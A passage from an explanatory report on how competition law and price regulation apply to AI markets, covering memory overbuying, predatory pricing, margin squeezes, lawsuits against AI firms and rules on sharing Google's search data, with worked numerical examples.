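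Memory prices were already rising, then rose much faster. By the end of 2025, some memory kits for personal computers had more than doubled in price within a few months. The timing is consistent with the claim that OpenAI reserved memory to keep it from competitors.

It also fits a simpler explanation, that many companies wanted more memory than the factories could make. Shilov (2026) reported in *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* that large customers were making commitments to secure supply. A month later, Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026) reported $950 billion of agreements with Nvidia, Broadcom and other American companies. New memory factories take years to build, so a modest increase in demand can raise prices sharply. If the extra supply and the fall in other buyers' demand caused by a 1 percent price rise total only 0.25 percent,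 then 10 percent more demand raises the price by about 40 percent.

OpenAI's later difficulties favour the simpler explanation, because a company that had cornered the memory market would not still be short of supply. Jie (2026) reports in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that Altman returned to South Korea a year after the agreements, still needing to secure enough memory. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that the visit produced no announced deal, and that Samsung had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory, the kind used beside AI chips, that it would make in 2027. Parekh argues that the shortage benefits the few companies that make memory, which suggests that sellers have more power than buyers.

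A case against OpenAI under the Weyerhaeuser test would probably fail. OpenAI loses money, but its losses include research and free service, so they don't show that expensive memory pushed its costs above its revenue. It also has little chance of forcing memory prices down later, because Nvidia and the large cloud companies would still be buying. But the test would not cover a cheaper form of overbuying. A letter of intent may cost almost nothing to sign, so a company could use one to frighten its rivals into paying more without making the losses the Court requires.

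Reservations can mislead suppliers even when nobody intends harm. If three developers each reserve memory for the same expected customers, manufacturers may build factories for three times the real demand. A similar problem has appeared in electricity. After the Ohio utility AEP required new data centres to pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Many developers had apparently reserved power they weren't sure they needed.

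AI companies' purchases have tended to raise electricity prices, whereas a monopsonist would want to lower them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, the highest the rules allowed, largely because of expected demand from data centres.

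### Where the evidence is strong

The evidence of monopsony is strongest for published content, where Google controls a source of readers that many publishers can't do without. It is weaker for research staff, because companies still compete fiercely to hire the best researchers, and weakest for chips, memory and electricity, where buyers have been paying more. Even for content, nobody knows how much more Google would pay if publishers could refuse freely. The new opt-out may help show this. If Google starts paying publishers who threaten to opt out, its hold over them probably explains much of why it paid nothing before. If most publishers stay without payment, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may value the exposure or may be too easy to replace.

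## What competition law can do about a dominant firm's prices

Competition law gives courts no general power to correct prices, and a company may lawfully dominate its market. American plaintiffs rely mostly on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. In Europe, Article 102 of the EU treaty and a nearly identical British law ban the abuse of a dominant position, which includes imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices."

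Plaintiffs must first show that the company is dominant, unless they are challenging an agreement. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and American judges usually look for about two thirds. Nvidia would probably meet either standard for GPUs. Probably no seller of models would, since Du's estimate of OpenAI's share in early 2026 was 34 percent. A court could define a narrower market, such as models for writing code, but the leader there changes often.

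### High prices

In the United States, a dominant firm can charge what it likes. The Supreme Court said in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that charging monopoly prices is "an important element of the free-market system," because the prospect of them encourages companies to take risks and innovate. Plaintiffs can still use a high price as evidence of monopoly power, or to measure damages once they have proved some other offence.

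The European rule comes from United Brands (1978), a case about Chiquita bananas. A court asks whether the gap between price and cost is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The European Commission lost on this point because it had not worked out what the bananas cost. It had relied instead on lower prices in Ireland, where United Brands said it was losing money.

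An AI provider's cost for any one product is hard to establish because several products share the cost of training a model. Suppose a provider spends $1.2 billion training a model. It takes in $1 billion selling tokens to developers and spends $300 million serving them. A chatbot built on the same model brings in $2 billion, and developers use 60 percent of all tokens. If the provider divides the training cost by token use, developer sales bear $720 million of it and lose $20 million. If it divides the cost by revenue, they bear $400 million and make a profit of $300 million.

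| How the court divides the training bill | Developers' share | Total cost of serving developers | Price compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tokens used | $720 million | $1,020 million | 2% below |
| By revenue | $400 million | $700 million | 43% above |
| All to the chatbot, since the provider would have trained the model for it anyway | $0 | $300 million | 233% above |

Each method is defensible, but dividing the training bill by revenue also means that raising a price raises the apparent cost. If the provider doubled the token price and lost no customers, developers' share of the bill would rise from $400 million to $600 million.

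Courts can sometimes rely on comparisons instead. In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled that Apple's commission of up to 30 percent on app sales was excessive and unfair, and estimated a competitive rate for distributing apps at 17.5 percent. Apple said it would appeal. A court could similarly compare a closed AI model with an open-weight one, but it would have to decide how much of the price difference reflects better quality. A price clearly above cost may still be lawful. In 2024 the same tribunal found that BT's prices for landlines were excessive but not unfair, so BT's customers received no damages.

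### Prices below cost

A price can also be unlawful because it is too low. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and charges more once they have gone. The US Supreme Court set the test for this in Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco (1993). The price must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost, and under section 2 there must be a dangerous probability that the seller will recover its losses later. In Weyerhaeuser, the Court later adapted this test to the overbuying of inputs.

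European law is stricter. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had offered flour millers low prices to punish a small British competitor for moving into plastics. In AKZO v. Commission (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant company abuses its position by charging less than average variable cost (the running cost per unit). A price above that but below average total cost is an abuse only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Later rulings confirmed that the Commission does not have to prove the company could recover its losses.

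Flat subscriptions are hard to assess under both tests because the cost depends on how much subscribers use the service. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. Nine out of ten subscribers each use $5 of computing, and the tenth uses $200. The average running cost is $24.50, so the price is unlawful under AKZO. If the provider limits the heaviest users to $100 of computing each, the average falls to $14.50. If training adds $8 per subscriber, the total cost is $22.50, which is still above the price, and a court would have to look for evidence of a plan.

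The closest precedent is Wanadoo, a French internet provider that the Commission fined €10.35 million in 2003 for selling broadband subscriptions at a loss. The Commission spread the cost of winning each customer over four years before comparing costs with prices. An AI provider would want to spread its training costs in the same way, but four years is far too long for a model that customers may abandon within months.

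A free service is priced below cost by any measure unless the court also counts the income it helps to generate. Suppose that of every 100 users, 95 pay nothing and cost the provider $1 each a month, while five pay $20 and cost $8 each. Together they bring in $100 and cost $135. If advertising earns another 50 cents from each free user, income rises to $147.50 and covers the running costs. The result therefore depends on whether the court treats the free service as a separate product.

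An American plaintiff would have more trouble proving that the provider could recover its losses. If the provider loses $4 billion driving out its rivals and new ones take six months to catch up, it needs extra profits at a rate of $8 billion a year to break even. Other companies can also keep running an open-weight model after its developer goes bankrupt. Recovery is more plausible for assistants that hold a business's documents and routines, because customers would find it harder to leave. The American test may miss some predatory pricing, but the European one could make a dominant provider raise low prices that its customers like.

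### Squeezing a customer that is also a rival

Suppose a model provider charges $10 per million tokens. A small firm buys the tokens for a coding tool, and each of its users needs three million a month. The provider also sells a similar tool. Both tools cost users $35 a month, and serving each user costs $10 a month on top of the tokens. Supplying a million tokens costs the provider $4.

| Per user per month | Small firm's tool | Provider's tool |
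|---|---|---|
| Price | $35 | $35 |
| Cost of tokens | $30 | $12 |
| Other costs | $10 | $10 |
| Profit | −$5 | $13 |

The small firm loses money although it is just as efficient at making coding tools. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The European test asks whether the provider's own tool could make a profit if it had to buy tokens at the price the provider charges its rivals:

R − W − d ≥ 0

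Here R is the price of the tool, W is what a rival pays for one user's tokens, and d is the other costs of serving that user. The provider fails this test because 35 − 30 − 10 is −5.

The provider also gives up that $5 when a user moves from the small firm's tool to its own. It earns $13 from each of its own users, but it earned $18 from the tokens it sold the small firm to serve that user. A provider that accepts this loss may hope to charge more once the small firm has gone. It may also have an innocent reason, since each new user who had neither tool before adds $13.

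An American court would probably dismiss the small firm's case. In Pacific Bell v. linkLine (2009), independent internet providers claimed that AT&T charged them too much to use its lines and charged its own internet customers too little. The Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to leave them a profit. It also held that the providers could not combine two failed claims into a valid one. A rival could win only if the retail price was predatory, and in the example $35 is well above the provider's cost of $22.

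The European Court of Justice treats the squeeze as an abuse in itself. In Deutsche Telekom (2010), the company had at first charged rivals more for access to its telephone lines than it charged its own retail customers. The German regulator had approved the charges to rivals, but the Court upheld a fine against the company because it could have raised its retail prices. In TeliaSonera (2011), the Court added that the rule applies even if the company has no duty to supply and its rivals could manage without the input. Harm to competition is harder to show when rivals could manage without the input, unless the retail price is below what they pay for it.

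The provider in the example could comply by cutting its token price to $8.33 or by raising the price of its own tool to $40. The second choice would save the small firm, but each of the provider's users would pay $5 more a month. If the small firm could switch to an equally good model at $8 per million tokens, it would make a profit of $1 per user without a court's help. A squeeze therefore matters most when the small firm's customers insist on one particular model.

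### Refusing supply and favouring some customers

A provider could also stop selling to the small firm altogether. American companies are usually free to choose their customers. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price. In Trinko, the Supreme Court placed that case at or near the limit of section 2. It also warned that forcing companies to share would require judges to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms. Federal courts in California, where most leading AI companies are based, now find such a refusal unlawful only if the company ended a profitable arrangement for no conceivable reason except to exclude a rival.

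That standard is hard to meet. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude models. Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, but also that Anthropic was short of computing power. The shortage alone would probably defeat a claim under the California standard.

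The traditional European test is also strict. Under Bronner (1998), a case about newspaper deliveries in Austria, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the rival, and the rival must have no real or potential substitute for the dominant company's service. But in its Android Auto ruling of February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that a rival doesn't have to prove it has no substitute if the dominant company built its platform for others to use. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with an app for charging electric cars. The ruling may help developers, because AI providers build their services for outside companies to use. A provider could still try to justify a refusal on security grounds.

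Charging customers different prices is rarely unlawful in itself. In the United States, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination between competing buyers, but only for physical goods, so it covers chips but probably not tokens or cloud computing. European law also covers services. Under a 2018 ruling about the Portuguese company MEO, a customer must show that the price difference could distort competition, not just that it paid more.

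Bologa reports that Gail Slater, the former top antitrust official at the US Justice Department, worries about a dominant cloud company giving its own AI products better prices or more computing power. Bologa adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other American competition agency, is reportedly investigating Arm, which designs processors that other companies build on and now competes with them in data-centre chips.

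A court can dismiss an antitrust suit even when it accepts that the plaintiff was harmed. *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed suits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media. According to *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026), the judge acknowledged that publishers had been harmed. Montti sees a gap between worries about monopoly power and what federal law covers. Britain's CMA had ordered Google to offer publishers an opt-out about four months earlier, but it used a newer law that lets it set rules for a company in advance.

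### The suit over OpenAI's computing power

On 13 October 2025 eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California. They allege in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that an agreement forced OpenAI to buy all its computing from Microsoft, which was building a competing assistant, Copilot. They say Microsoft kept OpenAI short of computing, which made ChatGPT slower, worse and more expensive than it would otherwise have been. In theory, such a shortage could raise prices. In the earlier example with a marginal cost of 20, cutting a monopolist's capacity from 40 units to 30 raises its price from 60 to 70.

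The subscribers say that when Microsoft eased the restriction in June 2025 and let OpenAI buy computing from Google, OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by 80 percent. This is their best evidence, and it matches OpenAI's price cut for its o3 model, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens. But OpenAI credited the cut to more efficient software, and it was also facing competition from DeepSeek and others. Because the cut has several possible causes, it is weak evidence for any one of them.

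The subscribers also didn't buy tokens. Those who said what they paid gave a price of $19.99 or $20 a month, and those still subscribing in October 2025 were paying the same as before the restriction eased. They therefore have to show that they received a worse service for the same money, which is harder to measure than a higher price. They say that in early 2025 OpenAI's models cost 136 to 200 times as much as competitors'. The lower figure matches the ratio between the prices of GPT-4.5, an unusually expensive OpenAI model, and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's o1, a closer equivalent to R1, cost about 27 times as much as R1.

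The subscribers asked for triple damages and "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business (Mealey's, *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership*, 2025). Microsoft asked the court in December to end the case (Law360, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*). At a later hearing, Microsoft called the alleged injury indirect and speculative, according to MLex, a legal news service. The subscribers had bought from OpenAI, not from Microsoft. The court has since narrowed the suit (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

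In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI ended a different restriction, Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Elon Musk's antitrust claims against the two companies may also get a hearing. He appears to be the only private plaintiff so far to have broadly challenged the alliances between AI companies (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026).

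### The suit over a joint slowdown

American law is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about one company's prices. Judges condemn a plain agreement to fix prices or limit output without asking whether the companies are dominant or the prices are reasonable. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under section 1 (Buist v. Anthropic), alleging that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

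This resembles a limit on output if better models count as output. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model worth $30 to them. Competition would have made next year's model worth $36, but under the agreement it is worth only $33. The subscriber gains $13 instead of $16, the same loss as from a $3 price increase.

The subscribers rely on the companies' public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of the other three companies replied that day that they agreed, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. According to Stan's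 *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the subscribers treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to delay a product. The Supreme Court held in Twombly (2007) that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The subscribers also sued six days after the essay appeared, so they had little time to suffer any loss.

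The companies' safety concerns may not be a defence even if they are genuine, and the subscribers do not claim they are fake. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let companies decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. A common safety test, which each company could pass at its own speed, would be easier to defend than an agreed delay. Companies may also lobby the government together for regulation or an exemption, and the subscribers don't object to that. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that by 3 October the court had not allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all subscribers.

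### The request for an exemption

AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had suggested a narrow one. The administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspects the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. President Trump had already rejected calls for regulation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A senior American official was less dismissive, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition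 Mitigates Risk*).

An exemption alone would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because followers would catch up sooner if only the leading companies slowed down. The suspicion makes more sense if regulation also slows the followers, so Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. But a slowdown that did not bind followers would also do less for safety, so companies with honest motives would ask for both as well.

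The wording of any antitrust exemption for sharing AI safety information would matter a great deal. Companies that share details of a dangerous flaw don't need to know each other's prices or release dates. If they could also discuss how much computing each planned to buy, they could keep prices high without mentioning them. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Similar guidance on AI safety would be a narrower approach than an exemption. It could protect useful conversations, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

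### How long cases take

Most of the important pricing cases took longer than the AI industry has been selling chatbots.

| Case | Complaint, suit or inquiry began | Ruling | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKZO (prices below cost) | 1982 | 1991 | 9 |
| Brooke Group (prices below cost) | 1984 | 1993 | 9 |
| Deutsche Telekom (margin squeeze) | 1999 | 2010 | 11 |
| linkLine (margin squeeze) | 2003 | 2009 | 6 |
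| Qualcomm (prices below cost) | 2010 | 2024 | 14 |
| Pfizer and Flynn (excessive prices) | 2013 | 2024 | 11 |

The OECD's index of model prices fell to about a fifth of its starting level in 27 months. If it kept falling at that rate for nine years, the length of the AKZO case, it would reach about 1/600 of that level, and an order about the original price would be useless. The Commission found that Qualcomm had sold modem chips below cost to eliminate a British rival, Icera. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 and closed its modem business in 2015, nine years before an EU court upheld most of Qualcomm's fine.

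Fines and damages can deter other companies, even when they come too late to help the victim. But plaintiffs seeking damages must estimate what prices would have been without the offence. In September 2025, almost five years after Facebook users sued, a judge rejected their claim, finding "too great an analytical gap" between the facts and their expert's conclusions (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025)). The same estimate would be harder for AI, where quality, usage and costs all change within months.

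Delay also affects remedies. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. When the judge chose the remedies in September 2025, he avoided the most severe ones and wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025)). That caution was reasonable if AI companies go on to challenge Google in search. If they don't, the expectation of competition will have helped Google keep its position.

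Authorities can act faster through interim orders, which apply while a case continues. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, a few weeks before existing chatbots were due to lose access. Such orders require urgency and a plausible case. They suit disputes over access better than disputes over price, because an authority can order a company to keep supplying a customer on last month's terms, but a new model has no earlier terms to restore.

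## Setting prices and access terms by rule

Competition cases deal with prices a company has already charged. A regulator can instead set the price or the terms of access in advance, as governments have long done for electricity, water and telephone lines. This avoids having to prove an abuse, but the regulator must work out what the price should be.

### Where to set a cap

Take the monopolist from the earlier example, with demand of P = 100 − Q and a marginal cost of 20, and suppose that training its model costs 1,000. If a regulator caps the price at marginal cost, the company loses the whole 1,000. The lowest price that covers all its costs is the smaller solution of

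(P − 20)(100 − P) = 1,000

which is about 35.5. At that price the company sells 64.5 units, and the deadweight loss falls from 800 to about 120.

| Cap | Units sold | Earnings above marginal cost | Left after training | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (price of 60) | 40 | 1,600 | 600 | 800 |
| 41 | 59 | 1,239 | 239 | 221 |
| 35.5 | 64.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 120 |
| 30 | 70 | 700 | −300 | 50 |
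| 20 | 80 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

A cap of 30 would look like a success at first. The company has already trained its current model and would keep selling it, earning 700 above its running costs. But it would later decide not to train the next model, because it would lose 300 by doing so. Investors may even refuse to pay for training before any cap exists, since they know a regulator will be tempted to lower the price once the money is spent.

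Setting the cap too low is much worse than setting it too high. At a price of 35.5, society gains about 2,080 from the model after the cost of training. A cap of 41, 5.5 too high, reduces that gain by 100, while a cap of 30, 5.5 too low, eliminates it if nobody trains the model. Even the uncapped monopoly would have been worth 1,400 to society. A regulator who is unsure of the costs should therefore set the cap somewhat high.

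To calculate 35.5, the regulator has to know demand, marginal cost and the cost of training. Fairly small changes in any of these alter the result.

| Change to the example | Lowest price that covers costs |
|---|---|
| The keenest buyer would pay 90 instead of 100 | 40 |
| Training costs 1,200 instead of 1,000 | 40 |
| Marginal cost falls from 20 to 10 | 23 |
| One training run in four fails | 43.7 |

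Failed training runs are the easiest cost to overlook. If one run in four produces a model that nobody wants, each successful model has to earn 1,333 to pay for the failures as well. A regulator who examined only the successful model's accounts would set the cap at 35.5, and the company would lose an average of 250 per attempt. The cap also has to apply to every kind of charge, because Athey and Scott Morton found that a monopolist that can't raise its usage fee will raise its access fee.

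### Hayek's difficulty

In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises when a mine closes, and no official has to know about the closure. A regulator who sets prices has to notice the change, estimate its size and issue a new decision. Until then, the price reflects only the regulator's last estimate of cost and scarcity.

Suppose chips run short, and the company in the example can supply only 40 units. Without a cap, it would charge 60, and the units would go to the buyers who valued them most, at 80 on average. At a cap of 35.5, buyers want 64.5 units. If the 40 available units go to these buyers at random, the average value of a unit to its buyer falls to about 68, and society loses about 490. That is four times the deadweight loss that the cap causes when chips are plentiful.

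When a cap keeps the price from rising, the company may ration its service in other ways, such as by quietly offering a weaker model. A cap on the price per token also wouldn't stop the cost of a job from rising if the model starts to use more reasoning tokens for it.

Hayek's objection applies less to regulating a monopoly than to regulating a competitive market, because a monopoly price is also a poor signal. The regulator's estimate only has to be closer to the true cost than the monopolist's price is, so it could be off by several units and still be an improvement. In a shortage, however, even a monopolist's price usefully allocates the supply.

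AI costs also change much faster than a water company's. The OECD's index of model prices roughly halved each year between early 2024 and early 2026. If that continued, a cap set at today's average price would be about twice the market price in a year and would restrain few providers.

Regulators can build an expected fall in costs into the cap. When Britain privatised its telephone monopoly in 1984, it let the company raise a group of prices each year by up to the rate of inflation minus three percentage points. The company kept anything it saved beyond that, so it had a reason to become more efficient. Published estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls range from 3.2-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task. For a task that costs $100 today, a cap based on these estimates could be anywhere from 10 cents to about $31 a year from now.

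### Capping the return on capital

American regulators have traditionally capped a utility's rate of return instead. The utility may charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a fixed percentage on the capital it has invested:

allowed revenue = running costs + s × K

Here K is the capital and s is the allowed return. If investors require a return of r, the company's profit beyond what it owes them is (s − r) × K. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that when s exceeds r, the company can increase this profit by using more capital than the job needs.

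Suppose an AI provider can serve the same customers in two ways. Investors require a return of 10 percent, and the regulator allows 15.

| | Fewer chips | More chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100 million | $200 million |
| Yearly running costs | $30 million | $25 million |
| True yearly cost, with capital at 10% | $40 million | $45 million |
| Customers pay, with capital at 15% | $45 million | $55 million |
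| Profit beyond the return investors require | $5 million | $10 million |

The provider buys more chips, which wastes $5 million a year and costs its customers an extra $10 million. It would also have little reason to bargain with Nvidia, because higher chip prices increase the capital on which it earns the allowed return. A regulator can refuse to count wasteful purchases, but would then have to judge how many chips an AI company needs. Economists who looked for this kind of overinvestment at American electricity companies in the 1970s got mixed results, so its size in AI is hard to predict. A price cap doesn't reward excess capital, but it tempts the company to save money by offering a worse service.

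### Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

Lawmakers often require access on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms instead of setting a price. The phrase is best known from patents on technical standards, such as the patents every phone maker needs to connect its phones to mobile networks.

Non-discrimination is the easiest part to check, since an official can compare one customer's contract with another's. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, want governments to impose it on dominant suppliers of computing power, complaining that dominant chip makers can decide who gets their technology with little transparency. In a shortage, the duty would have to cover quantities as well as prices. It wouldn't lower prices, because a monopolist can comply by charging every customer the same high price. A company that competes with its customers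 can charge its own division that price too, since the money never leaves the company, which is why European courts also test for a margin squeeze.

"Fair and reasonable" is harder to define. Suppose it costs a company 2 to prepare some data for a rival that would gain 50 from having it. A price based on cost would be about 2. A price based on value could be close to 50, which would leave the rival almost nothing to compete with.

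The owner might also ask for compensation for the customers it expects to lose. Economists call this the efficient component pricing rule:

access price = cost of access + profit the owner gives up

Suppose the monopolist's marginal cost of 20 consists of 15 for tokens and 5 for a tool built on them. It sells the tool at 60 and loses 40 in profit whenever a rival takes a sale, so under this rule it would charge the rival 15 plus 40, or 55, for the tokens. A rival that can build the tool for 5 breaks even at a price of 60, and one that can build it for 3 can charge as little as 58. Only rivals at least as efficient as the owner can compete under this rule, but customers still pay nearly the whole monopoly markup.

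### Google's search data in Europe

Google and the European Commission have argued over this choice between cost and value. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines its data on what people search for and click on, under FRAND terms. Google has far more of this data than anyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports a finding from an American trial about 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing within a week. People typed 93 percent of them only into Google and 4 percent only into Bing.

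Google began licensing a dataset of searches to rivals in March 2024, but few bought it. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the identical words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The data was four and a half months old on average. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that wants the data, said this privacy filter removed more than 99 percent of distinct searches. Rivals can already answer common searches well, so they most needed the rare ones that were missing. A low price would have helped them little, so any rule on price has to define the product too.

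On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google in detail how to comply. It based the price on what sharing the data costs, rejecting Google's proposal to base it on the data's worth. Rivals will get daily records and may use the service for five years instead of three. The rules also cover AI chatbots that search the web, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must start sharing by January 2027. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected that the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies (AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026)).

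A price based on cost gives the seller a reason to exaggerate its costs. Suppose sharing costs Google $4 million a year and five rivals split the cost equally. Each should pay $800,000, but if Google reported $10 million, each would pay $2 million. DuckDuckGo's Aurélien Mähl complains that rivals face strict audits while no outside auditor checks the costs Google reports. He says the duty depends on enforcement. DuckDuckGo would gain from stricter checks, but the concern is reasonable because only Google can see most of its costs.

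### Google's search data in the United States

The American order came from the government's monopoly case against Google. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) ruled in September that Google must share some data with "qualified competitors," and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the terms in December. The judge set one pricing rule for data and another for ready-made search results.

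| What Google must supply | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the web pages in its index, with a few facts about each | Marginal cost | No popularity or quality scores beyond a spam score |
| Data on users' behaviour that trains two of its ranking systems | Marginal cost | At least two deliveries, with the total left to the court |
| Search results, ready to show to users | No worse than Google's other customers get | 40 percent of a competitor's American searches in the first year, then less |

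Rivals may use the data for AI products as well as search engines. The court reserved the lowest price for information Google had already collected, because a low price can't discourage collection that has already happened. Ready-made results are a continuing service, and if they were very cheap, a rival might never build its own search engine. The limit on their use falls over time, also to encourage rivals to build their own.

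Even the meaning of "marginal cost" can be disputed. If it costs $10 million to anonymize the data and $10,000 to deliver each copy, a price that covers only delivery is $10,000. If ten competitors also split the cost of anonymizing the data, each pays about $1 million.

For search results, the court avoided estimating costs by using Google's existing contracts. But those contracts may already include a monopoly markup. If Google charges every customer $2 for a thousand searches that cost it 50 cents, a qualified competitor would pay $2 too. The rule also discourages Google from offering anyone a discount, since it would have to offer its competitors the same terms.

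Critics disagree about whether the order is too generous to rivals. AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* warns that rivals may rely on Google's work instead of investing in their own. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, argues that the judge cut the data down so far that it may not help them. The judge left out the popularity and quality data that the government had requested for each page, so a rival would learn that billions of pages exist but not which ones are worth visiting.

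A committee of technical experts will help run the system. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it work like the committee that supervised Microsoft two decades ago, which had staff on site and could read the company's source code. The paper also recommends that the committee treat any dispute that lasts over 30 days as a warning sign. (Employees of DuckDuckGo and of an advertising company helped write the proposal.) A price rule for one product of one company thus needs experts in software, privacy, economics and contract law for six years.

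Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google told the trial court that the government's proposed measures go beyond what the judge ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the largest search engine. But it is too early to say whether cheap data will produce a stronger competitor.

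### The fee for chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta's dispute over WhatsApp shows how a fee can replace a ban. Meta's terms shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. When European regulators objected, Meta offered to let the assistants back in for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors," but gave no figures.

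A small fee per message can have that effect. If Meta charged 5 cents for each message and a user received 20 a day, the rival would owe Meta about $30 a month for that user. Many chatbot subscriptions cost $20 a month, and most users pay nothing. Meta would have no such cost for its own assistant.

In the full decision, the Commission rejects Meta's argument that the fee had restored meaningful access, and makes Meta return to its earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Using the earlier terms meant the Commission didn't have to calculate a price. But carrying messages costs Meta something, so a price of zero is probably below its costs. Meta says it will appeal, and complains that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a service that many European businesses pay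 for.

That complaint has some merit, although it doesn't justify the fee. The Commission could have allowed a charge that covered only the cost of carrying the messages, but it would first have had to work out that cost, and small rivals might have left the market in the meantime. But if the investigation takes the full three years, the free terms will apply to a market very different from the one the Commission examined.

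### Leaving a cloud provider

Cloud companies have commonly charged customers egress fees for moving data out of their systems. Since January 2024, the EU's Data Act has limited what they can charge a departing customer to the cost of the move, and from 12 January 2027 it bans the charge entirely. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped charging customers who leave completely by the spring of 2024, so the ban mainly prevents these fees from coming back and extends the rule to smaller providers.

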